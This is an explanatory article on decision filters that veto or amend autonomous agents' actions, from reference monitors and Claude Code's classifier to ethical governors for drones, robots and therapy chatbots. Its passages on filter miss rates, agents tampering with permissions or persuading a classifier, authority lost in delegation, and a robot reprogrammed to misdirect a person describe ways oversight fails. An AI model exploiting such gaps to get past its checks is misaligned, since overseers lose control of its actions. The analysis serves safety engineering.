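# Decision filters that override unacceptable agent actions, and the limits of what they assure in multi-agent systems

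## What is a decision filter, and where does it sit?

A decision filter is a component of an autonomous system that receives each action the system is about to take and lets it through, stops it or replaces it with another. The system's agent is a program, with or without a robot body, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to complete a task. A proposed action is one the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. Engineers place filters around flight controls, driving software and mobile robots, and more recently around language-model agents that run commands on a computer or spend money.

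Decision filters have roots in three fields. Computer security contributed the checkpoint that every request must pass. Control engineering contributed the supervisor that overrides a controller shortly before physical danger. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, which switches from a high-performance controller to a simpler trusted one. In machine ethics, the study of how machines might act within moral rules, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan proposed a comparable check on autonomous weapons in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. The fields still use different names (safety filter, run time assurance, guardrail, governor), but ideas now move between them. For example, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the control engineers' definition to generative AI agents almost unchanged.

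### The filter as a function

Let *h* be the history so far, meaning the record of past observations and actions. Let *a* be the proposed action, *A* the set of actions open to the agent, and ⊥ a refusal, after which nothing happens. A decision filter is then a function

*F*(*h*, *a*) ∈ *A* ∪ {⊥}.

A filter passes the proposed action *a* if it outputs *a*, vetoes it if it outputs ⊥, and amends it if it outputs any other action. The action a filter uses when it rejects a proposal, such as braking, waiting or handing over to a person, is the fallback action.

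*Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a theory of supervised coding agents, uses the veto-only version. Its filter is a set of yes-or-no checks, and an action passes if none of them blocks it. When the filter blocks an action, the agent does nothing, so filtering does not make acceptable actions more likely. For example, if an agent would propose a forbidden deletion with probability 0.3 and a harmless edit with probability 0.7, the filtered agent does nothing with probability 0.3 and still makes the edit with probability 0.7. Asking the agent again until it proposes something acceptable is a different design, and its result is undefined if the agent proposes only forbidden actions.

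Control engineers more often amend the proposed action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that maps the system's state and the controller's desired input to an actual input. Its first aim is to keep the system within its safety constraints, and its second is to stay as close to the desired input as those constraints allow. The function takes the current state, whereas Dinu and Zeba's takes the history. For a vehicle, position and speed may be all that matters. But buying printer ink may be sensible once and absurd the fourth time in a week, and telling the difference requires a record of the earlier orders.

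### One proposal, from perception to execution

For example, a warehouse robot might be carrying a pallet down an aisle at 2 metres per second when its cameras detect a person standing 2.5 metres ahead. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its planner proposes holding speed for another half second. That action would not itself hit the person, but it would move the robot 1 metre closer, leaving only 1.5 metres to stop. The filter therefore sends the motors a braking command instead of the proposed action, and the robot stops half a metre from the person. The cameras then take a new reading and the cycle repeats.

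The calculation depends on its inputs. If the camera reading is half a second old and the person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the spare half metre is already gone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and systems for machines that act in the physical world, therefore requires the filter to have fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. The survey also gives each batch of proposed motions an expiry time, after which the filter withholds them unless it has rechecked them.

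A purchasing agent goes through the same loop in software. A company asks it to keep a stockroom supplied. The agent reads the stock levels and some supplier emails, then proposes a €9,000 order from a firm the company has never used. The filter compares the order with the spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and the month's earlier orders. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of this kind, which Fatmi's own company develops. The gate can permit an action, deny it, or defer it until a person decides. It first rewrites each request into a standard form, so that two differently formatted requests for the same thing get the same verdict. If it permits the action, it issues a signed permit tied to that form, and the tool that carries out the action should accept nothing without one. If the gate times out or finds no policy, it denies or defers. The design also handles agents that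 submit the same order twice. In Fatmi's test on a single workstation, a million copies of one request spread over 64 parallel workers never caused the action to be executed twice.

### How a filter differs from training, approval and monitoring

Training changes which actions an agent tends to propose, whereas a filter checks each proposed action without changing those tendencies. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, illustrate the difference with a simulated racing car. They trained a driving policy on tracks with gentle corners and tested it on tracks with sharp ones. Without a filter, the car crashed on 45 of 60 laps. With a filter whose model of the car matched the simulator, it crashed on none, but its laps were slower (about 30 seconds, against 23.6 for the unfiltered laps it completed). A filter does not make an agent more skilled,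 and Dinu and Zeba point out that a tightly restricted agent can still leave its task unfinished.

Asking a person to approve each action puts a check in the same place in the loop, but that check depends on the person's attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduces a filter to take over most of these decisions, reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97% and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused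 only about 5%.

This is a vendor's study of its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so the human figure may be too low for people protecting work they care about. Those conditions less easily explain the decline over a session. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

An "in-built" filter differs from human approval in that it ships as part of the system and decides without a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which no person could have done the filter's job. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio to recover and got no response. At the instructor's third call,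 the jet's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The agent it overrode was a human, but this made no difference to how the filter worked. An in-built filter may still fall back on a person. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Monitoring after the fact can show who authorised a payment and help to recover it, but it cannot stop the payment from going out. This is Fatmi's main argument for a check before execution, since agents now issue refunds, revoke access and reconfigure servers faster than anyone reads logs. Records are still useful alongside a filter. Fatmi's gate stores the policy version and system state behind each verdict so that an investigator can rerun the decision later.

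### The reference monitor

The requirements that engineers set for such a component date back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. Anderson recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. He required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. All three requirements also apply to decision filters, which check proposed actions instead of attempts to use data, programs or devices.

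In a 1975 paper that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder call the first demand complete mediation. For a decision filter, this means that every action with an effect must pass through the filter first. They apply the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well, and they distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The purchasing agent breaks the condition if it can reach a supplier's website through an ordinary browser. Dinu and Zeba explicitly assume complete mediation in their theory, and add that the facts must not change between the check and the action. Engineers have to meet these conditions through the way they connect the system, because the formula for *F* does not guarantee them.

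Even a design built around complete mediation can fall slightly short of it. Fatmi calls the Faramesh gate non-bypassable and reports that none of tens of thousands of deliberate bypass attempts succeeded. But Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which, taken literally, means that about seven in ten thousand execution attempts ended in an execution without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test harness injected on purpose.

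Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements. Claude Code's filter doesn't check file reads, or edits inside the project folder. It ignores user rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, such as blanket permission to run Python, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the filter. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete. By Anderson's reasoning, that list is part of the filter, just as the classifier is.

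The second demand concerns tampering, which can be as simple as an agent editing its own permission settings. Claude Code's default rules forbid this. An agent could also tamper by persuading Claude Code's classifier, which is itself a language model, to give a bad verdict. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

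The third demand concerns whether the filter itself is correct. Anderson reasoned that because the system's security depends on the reference monitor, the system cannot be certified unless someone can establish that the monitor works correctly in every case. His counterexample was GCOS III, an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too large to examine this way. The first two demands ensure that the filter's verdict takes effect, even when it is wrong. A language-model classifier cannot be analyzed as exhaustively as Anderson had in mind, so its developers have to estimate how often it errs.

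A filter's correctness must also be judged against a specification, an explicit statement of which actions or outcomes are unacceptable. Anderson's specification was a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted uses in the cells. Claude Code's default specification consists of more than twenty rules in ordinary language. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which is checking whether it meets its users' needs. A purchasing filter that enforces a €10,000 limit without fail passes verification but fails validation if the company meant the limit to be €1,000.

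### Missed violations and wrongful blocks

A filter can err by passing an unacceptable action (a missed violation) or by blocking an acceptable one (a wrongful block). Most filters decide by comparing a score or margin with a threshold. When the scores of acceptable and unacceptable actions overlap, a stricter threshold blocks more of both.

Anthropic's published figures for its two-stage classifier show the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. It blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons at length about the actions the first has flagged and releases those it judges harmless. With both stages, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and missed violations rose to 17%. The 17% comes from only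 52 real cases, so the true rate could be well above or below it, but the miss rate also rose on a set of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In the racing simulation, the same trade-off is between lap time and crashes. On a track with the grip that the filter assumed, Borquez and Fisac's cautious setting was about a second a lap slower than the permissive one, and neither crashed. When they lowered the grip without updating the filter, the permissive setting crashed on 10 of 60 laps and the cautious one on none. Better information can improve both speed and safety. A third version, which became more cautious only in situations unfamiliar to the driving policy, crashed on no laps in either condition and was about as fast as the permissive setting on normal grip. Borquez and Fisac call these results preliminary. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness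 Guarantee* (2026) sets a separate design target for each of the two errors. The filter must keep the system out of failure states, and it may override the controller only when a safe way of continuing is unlikely to exist.

The errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A user whose legitimate command fails will complain, while a missed violation may look like normal operation until the damage appears. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended that a filter refuse by default and list what it permits. A mistake in such a list usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets an unacceptable action through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

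### Assurance and multi-agent systems

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system meets its safety requirements. An assurance case sets out that argument with its evidence and assumptions. Testing alone is rarely enough. Anderson observed that when hired attackers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown. Filters appeal to engineers because they reduce the work of assurance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking a filter is generally simpler than checking the controller behind it, does not get harder as the controller becomes more complex, and does not have to start again whenever the controller changes. The confidence required depends on the use. Commercial aviation works with failure probabilities of around one in a billion flight hours. A filter that misses 17% of dangerous commands may prevent a great deal of harm, but it cannot support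 a claim of that order.

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment, and the outcome depends on their joint action, meaning what all of them do at the same step. The function *F* takes only one agent's history and proposal. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of €8,000, and each has a filter that allows orders up to €5,000. If each places a €4,500 order at the same time, both orders pass and the company overspends. Information about what the user authorised can also be lost when one agent delegates to another. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent's filter receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so a task that no user requested looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs one check at the handover, when the filter still has the user's request, and another when the results come back.

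## How does a filter judge that an action is unacceptable?

The warehouse robot's filter only had to compare the robot's stopping distance with the distance to the person, but few specifications can be checked with a single measurement. Other filters apply written rules, simulate each action's consequences, rank competing reasons, or estimate risk with a model trained on examples. Many of these filters come from machine ethics, so their specifications cover harms such as unlawful killing and breach of confidence as well as collisions.

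### Written rules

The ethical governor that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan described in 2009 checks the attacks that an armed drone's software proposes. It sits between the controller that chooses the drone's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out, and it intervenes only when a proposal involves lethal force. They built a prototype and ran it in simulation. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set limits.

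The specification is a set of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint has a plain-language description, a note of its origin and a logical formula that a program can evaluate. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key authorisation. Constraints from the rules of engagement, the orders that define when a force may fire during a particular mission, go into a temporary store.

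For each proposed attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, mission boundaries and the proposed action into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the authorised zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes them every time it receives a proposal.
2. It checks that the identification of the target is certain enough, then evaluates the active prohibitions. All of them must be false, so a single true one stops the attack.
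3. It evaluates the obligations, such as a rule that enemy convoys must be engaged. At least one of them must be true.
4. It searches for the least harmful way to carry out the attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it goes through the release positions that would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated casualties and damage. If the estimate is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
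5. If any of these checks fails, it suppresses the attack and the drone resumes its mission. It also tells the planning software which constraints failed, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

The default is not to fire, because the obligation check requires that a rule call for the attack, even if the attack breaks no rule. The search in step 4 lets the governor change a proposed attack as well as veto it, so the attack it permits may use a different weapon or position from the one the controller proposed.

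In one simulated scenario, the drone detects enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an authorised zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor suppresses it because one constraint prohibits engaging targets near cultural landmarks, and the prototype treats a cemetery as a landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stands near a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The search finds a release position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack based on a table that lists how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity, from none at the lowest to a great deal at the highest. The table's values are hypothetical and were chosen for the demonstration.

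This reasoning depends on the assertions in step 1. Arkin and colleagues call it "a major assumption" that machines will be able to tell targets apart accurately, and measure their own uncertainty, despite the confusion of war. If the perception software confidently mistakes a civilian lorry for an enemy vehicle, the governor will permit an unlawful attack even if every later step works as designed. The demonstrations did not test this assumption, since their scenarios supplied the necessary information from the start, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*.

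### Predicted consequences

A rule written in advance, such as one about cemeteries, helps only in situations that someone anticipated. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead gave their robot a simulator, called a consequence engine, that predicts the result of each action the robot could take. The filter then judges each action by its predicted result.

Their example has a robot and a person both heading towards a hole in the ground. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10. The engine scores the robot and the person separately:

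| Robot's action | Robot | Person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the filter passes the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it passes only the actions that are least dangerous to the person. In this example the person's scores differ, so only "ahead right" passes, and the robot bumps into the person to keep her out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule resembles Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, but they do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

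A Robohub article on the consequence engine describes it as a governor that only rules out actions. In the example, however, ruling out three of the four actions amounts to choosing the fourth. Such a filter can direct an agent's behaviour almost completely if the agent's options include a good one.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the human and drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not detect. The second robot turned away from obstacles, so the first could save it by getting in its way. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations at about 600 times real time. Each half-second cycle therefore allowed 300 seconds of simulated movement, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. To score that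 many actions, they replaced the hand-assigned values with formulas that gave better scores to positions near the robot's goal and, more strongly, to positions near a robot in danger.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one "human" in the arena, it kept the "human" from falling in every run. The researchers then added a second "human", with both starting at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved both 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times.

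In *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) writes that the 14 failures occurred because the robot "sometimes dithers". It started towards one "human", detected the danger to the other, turned, and ran out of time to save either, although it clearly had time to save one. The engine made a new choice every half second with no memory of the previous one, so the robot could abandon a rescue it had begun. The successes depended a good deal on chance, because small differences in position and timing sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other.

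The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between the two people, but they left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. Their reason is only partly convincing. Whom to save may be an ethical question, but a rule to finish one rescue before starting another doesn't rank one person above the other, and it would probably have prevented many of the failures.

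In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the consequence engine to allow model checking, an exhaustive check of a program's possible runs. Their filter first keeps the actions with the lowest total danger to humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest danger to robots. This order prevents any benefit to a robot from outweighing harm to a human, which a weighted sum does only if the designer chooses suitable weights. Because the filter adds up the danger to humans, it also prefers one casualty to two. If saving either of two people leaves the other in the hole, both actions score 10 and both pass. When the robot is equally safe either way, it takes whichever action brings it closer to its own destination.

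### Reasons with priorities

Some harms do not fit on a single scale of danger. A chatbot that provides therapy, for example, may have to choose between protecting a patient's privacy and getting help for the patient. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* to illustrate a governor that reasons about explicit moral considerations. They argue that most AI agents use a single decision procedure both to pursue goals and to observe moral limits, which makes it hard to find out why an agent acted as it did or to correct its moral judgement separately.

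In GRACE, a moral module works out which types of action are permissible in the current situation, and a separate decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action. A guard then blocks that action if it doesn't belong to a permissible type. The guard is the decision filter, and the moral module gives it a new specification for each situation.

The moral module uses a set of default rules of the form *P* → *φ*: if *P* is true, that is a reason to do *φ*. A ranking determines which reason prevails when two conflict. Jahn and colleagues adapted this logic from the philosopher John Horty. Their therapy assistant starts with two defaults:

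- *δ*₁: if information is private, protect it.
- *δ*₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This outranks *δ*₁.

A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and they have expressed no wish, so only *δ*₁ applies. The assistant protects the location and does nothing. A moral advisor, who might be a human overseer or a committee of experts, tells the system that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a third default:

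- *δ*₃: if harm is foreseeable, report the risk. This also outranks *δ*₁.

If the patient writes the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene, *δ*₂ and *δ*₃ conflict, and neither has priority. The moral module permits either reporting the risk or following the patient's wish, and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. If that module chooses to report the risk by telephone, the guard can still reject a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

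The example also shows two weaknesses. The advisor's correction comes only after the assistant has failed to act, which may be too late in a case of self-harm. The system also returns the hardest choice to the component that the governor is meant to restrain. Jahn and colleagues defend this by arguing that the decision-making module can weigh things that the formal logic cannot, such as how likely the patient is to carry out the threat. The advisor can also add a ranking later. The therapy cases are illustrations, not experiments. Jahn and colleagues mention two earlier proof-of-concept implementations, but they leave it to later work to measure how reliable GRACE is, how much it reduces performance, and how well it takes advice from real people.

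### Several reasoners and an arbiter

Different principles may call for different kinds of evidence. Dennis and Fisher observe that simulating movement is a good way to predict collisions but a poor way to judge whether an action threatens someone's free will. They therefore propose a governor with several "evidential reasoners", each covering one concern, such as safety or privacy, and an arbiter that decides between them. Cardoso, Ene and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem*, built an early version with one reasoner for safety and one for human autonomy. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) turns the idea into reusable code. BDI (belief, desire, intention) is a way of programming agents in terms of their information about the world, their goals and the plans they have committed to. Although the reasoners are programmed as agents, together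 they form a single filter for a single system.

In the first demonstration, a robot accompanies a person around a grid in which some squares are radioactive. The safety reasoner suggests moving closer to the person or issuing a warning when there is danger. The autonomy reasoner suggests keeping away, and it counts the person as annoyed once the robot has stayed close for more than three steps in a row. Each reasoner attaches a value to its suggestion, and the arbiter multiplies that value by the reasoner's weight and picks the suggestion with the highest result.

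Suppose the person is near a highly radioactive square and the robot is too far away to give a warning, but the person is still annoyed from earlier. The safety reasoner suggests moving closer and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with a value of 3. With the published code's weights of 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy, moving closer wins by 3.6 to 3. If the weights are equal, the suggestion the arbiter checks first wins, because the arbiter replaces its current best only with a strictly higher value.

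The developers varied the weights in 200-step simulations. The person stepped on radioactive squares more often when autonomy had more weight. Giving safety more weight made the robot annoy the person more but did not reduce their exposure, because warnings already had high values. Developers can adjust weights easily, but they may have to run the system to see the effects.

The second demonstration replaces weights with recommendations of yes, no or maybe. A smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room, and each reasoner can suggest a response: alerting the authorities (legal), warning the teenager (privacy), warning the parents (safety) or logging the event (reliability). The arbiter forwards every suggestion marked yes. If there are none, it uses a ranking of the reasoners and takes the "maybe" from the one ranked highest. In the sample run, the privacy reasoner gave the only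 yes, so the home warned the teenager, even though the ranking puts safety first and privacy third.

### Learned estimates of risk

In all of these designs, someone has to write down the rules, scores or reasons. A learned filter takes its standard from labelled examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built one for a robot arm. They trained DistilBERT, a language model, on a dataset of texts that describe morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. When the governor receives a written description of a task, the model estimates the probability *q* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score

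*R* = 0.6*q* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*.

Here *U* measures the model's uncertainty as one minus the larger of the two probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, and *V* is their variance. If *R* is below a threshold, the arm performs the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose.

The last two terms have little effect, although they look like an extra safeguard for cases in which the model is unsure. With only two labels, *q* determines both terms, and *U* is largest when the model is unsure while *V* is largest when it is certain, so they tend to offset each other. If *V* is the sample variance, 2(*q* − 0.5)², which fits the range of scores in the paper, *R* rises steadily from 0.1 at *q* = 0 to 0.4 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.7 at *q* = 1, so any threshold on *R* blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold on *q* alone. The only explicit logic in the published algorithm is the comparison with the threshold, although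 the word "neuro-symbolic" in the title implies a combination of learning and explicit logic.

The classifier labelled about 73% of 2,782 test descriptions correctly. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones (33%) and rejected 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). Missing a third of unacceptable cases is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the governor as a conservative safety filter. During training, the model's loss (a measure of its error) fell on the training examples but roughly tripled on held-out examples, which suggests that the model was memorising its training data. The arm existed only in simulation.

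This governor scores a description of the task without observing the scene. "Carry the pallet down the aisle" would get the same score whether or not a person was standing in the aisle, unless the description mentioned the person. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut therefore intend it to work alongside conventional sensor-based safety controllers, and they plan to add vision and detection of nearby people.

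Jahn and colleagues discuss Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. It predicted moral judgements with high accuracy, but even with that much training data it had systematic biases. Combining Delphi with explicit moral reasoning made it more consistent and more robust on scenarios designed to make it fail.

### Comparing the approaches

The designs differ in where the standard comes from, what the filter has to detect, how it handles conflicts between principles, and what explanation it can give for a verdict.

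| Design | Source of the standard | What the filter must perceive | How it settles conflicts | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | Laws of war and mission orders, as the programmers encode them | What the target is and what is near it | A prohibition defeats any obligation; a table weighs casualties against military necessity | Which constraint failed |
| Consequence engine | Danger scores set by engineers | The positions and movements of everyone at risk | Humans come before robots; ties remain open | The predicted outcome of each action |
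| GRACE | A moral advisor, case by case | Facts that count as reasons, such as a threat of self-harm | Ranked reasons; the agent decides unranked conflicts | Which reasons applied and which prevailed |
| Reasoners and arbiter | The developers of each reasoner, and whoever sets the weights or ranks | Different evidence for each reasoner | Weighted values or ranked recommendations | Which suggestion won |
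| Robot-arm governor | Whoever labelled the training texts | A written description of the task | One score covers everything | The estimated probability and uncertainty |

The source of a filter's standard matters because the rest of the filter can work with almost any standard. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots and two buttons on the floor. One robot stood in for a person who did not know which button would bring a reward. The other, an assistant, had that information. The assistant predicted the results of doing nothing, going to either button or pointing at either one, and scored each result. With the original scoring, it pointed to the correct button whenever the "person" headed for the wrong one. Changing a single line of the scoring code made the assistant go to the rewarded button itself, and another change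 to the same line made it direct the "person" to the wrong button.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars. The danger is greatest for filters that can choose actions themselves. If an attacker reverses the rules of a filter that can only veto, the agent still has to propose the harmful action, but the filter could also cause harm by blocking a braking command. In both types of filter, the few lines that define "unacceptable" need at least as much protection from tampering as the rest.

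Explanations matter more for filters than for many other programs. Dennis and Fisher note that people may put up with a satnav that chooses a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. Decisions based on rules or ranked reasons are clearly easier to explain. If the governor reports that it stopped an attack because of the landmark rule, a commander can check whether the site was really a cemetery and whether the rule should apply. A commander can't check a risk score of 0.62 in the same way. However, a learned model can judge situations that no rule-writer foresaw, though it is sometimes wrong.

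The standard can be learned from examples and still be expressed as rules. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson that learns from professional ethicists' judgements on particular dilemmas. Each option has scores for features such as harm and respect for autonomy, and GenEth compares two options by the differences between their scores. It uses the ethicists' judgements to derive inequalities that determine which option to prefer. For example, the inequalities might favour an option that is much better for privacy and only slightly worse for safety. A person can read these inequalities and dispute them. In one application, a care robot used eight features to choose between six actions, including reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer, and the resulting principle had 13 regions. But something other than GenEth has to work out how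 much harm or loss of autonomy each option involves. Most of the systems Dennis and Fisher survey have the same gap, because they either use very simple methods to produce this evidence or assume that it is available.

The rules of Claude Code's filter are also readable, but how its language model interprets them in a given case is as opaque as any other learned judgement.

### Can law and ethics be encoded at all?

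Each of these designs assumes that someone can express the relevant standard in a form a machine can apply. Dennis and Fisher note that there is no consensus on the nature of morality, on which values matter most, or on how to decide between competing rules in a particular situation. Jahn and colleagues object to fixed rules on practical grounds, because the designers must capture the full moral complexity of a setting before the system goes into use, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose agent.

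Even a rule that seems simple can change meaning when programmers encode it. The plain-language description of Arkin's landmark constraint prohibits attacks on cultural property, including religious buildings and historic monuments. The logical formula prohibits engaging any identified target near a cultural landmark. The formula is in one respect stricter than the description, because it protects soldiers who stand near a monument. Someone must also decide how close counts as "near" and whether a cemetery counts as a landmark, since the description doesn't specify either.

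Whether an action is acceptable also depends on context. A camera that may record freely in a warehouse should probably not do so in a patient's bedroom, even if the filter's rules are the same in both places. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, examines how such changes affect values that designers have encoded as rules or models. It proposes that the system include information about its context, in logical form, in its reasoning. This makes the encoding more flexible, but the designers still have to anticipate which features of the context matter.

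One reply is that a filter can still be useful if it covers only the clear cases and leaves the rest to people. A ban on attacking hospitals is much less controversial than a table of acceptable casualties, so a designer could keep the ban and leave every decision that needs the table to a commander. Dennis and Fisher expect that most everyday decisions involve at most one ethical consideration, and that many, such as whether to answer the front door, involve none. They also accept that, without an agreed moral philosophy, such systems can at best choose the right outcome most of the time. Winfield similarly claims that even minimally ethical robots could be useful.

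Some designs already restrict explicit ethical reasoning in this way. ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis and Fisher helped to build, is designed on the assumption that its tested behaviour is ethical in normal operation. It reasons explicitly about ethics only when exceptional circumstances force it to rely on newly generated plans, which it ranks by the principles they would violate, such as "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft".

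A filter restricted to clear cases must still be able to recognise them, which brings back the problem of perception. Attacking a hospital is clearly banned, but the filter may not be able to tell whether a damaged building is one. The filter also needs a default for unclear cases. Arkin's governor can withhold fire and let the drone continue its mission, because not attacking is usually the safer mistake. The robot beside the hole and the therapy assistant have no such option, since doing nothing may let someone come to harm. For this reason, Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoning must sometimes be proactive, able to suggest a new course of action as well as reject a bad one. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, make this a requirement for the separate ethical layer they design.

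## What replaces a rejected action, and how is a safe choice kept available?

Rejecting an action only helps if the agent has an acceptable alternative. A filter that looks only one step ahead can pass a series of harmless-looking actions that lead to a state in which every available action is unacceptable. To prevent this, the filter has to intervene while the agent can still avoid such a state, so it needs to know from which states that is possible.

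### A cart and a wall

In this example, a cart moves along a track divided into cells, with *d* empty cells between it and a wall. Its speed *v* is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step, the cart raises its speed by 1, keeps it the same or lowers it by 1, and then moves forward at the new speed. It cannot reverse, and it crashes if its new speed is greater than *d*.

If the cart brakes as hard as it can from speed *v*, it moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on down to zero. These distances add up to *v*(*v* − 1)/2, so the cart can still stop only if

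*d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

Suppose that *d* = 3 and *v* = 2. The cart has three possible actions:

| Action | Next state | Cells needed to stop from there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | *d* = 0, *v* = 3 | 3 | Veto |
| Hold speed | *d* = 1, *v* = 2 | 1 | Pass |
| Brake | *d* = 2, *v* = 1 | 0 | Pass |

None of these actions causes a crash on this step, so a filter that checked only the next state would pass all three. But accelerating takes the cart up to the wall at speed 3. The slowest it can go on the following step is 2, and there are no empty cells left, so it crashes whatever it does. Holding speed is acceptable, but the cart must then brake on each of the next two steps to stop just short of the wall.

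Hobbs and colleagues use the term "constraint set" for the states that currently break no rule, and "safe set" for the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

### Computing the safe set

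The formula for the cart relies on knowing that hard braking is the best way to avoid the wall. A more general procedure finds the safe set without this knowledge. It starts with all the acceptable states and removes each state where every action could lead outside the set. Removing those states may leave others without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until there are no more states to remove.

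In symbols, let *S*₀ be the set of acceptable states, and let Post(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that may follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Each round computes

*S*ₖ₊₁ = {*s* ∈ *S*ₖ : Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*ₖ for some action *a*}.

When a round changes nothing, the remaining set *S* is a fixed point of the procedure, and it is the safe set. For a cart with a top speed of 4, the rounds raise the smallest acceptable value of *d* as follows:

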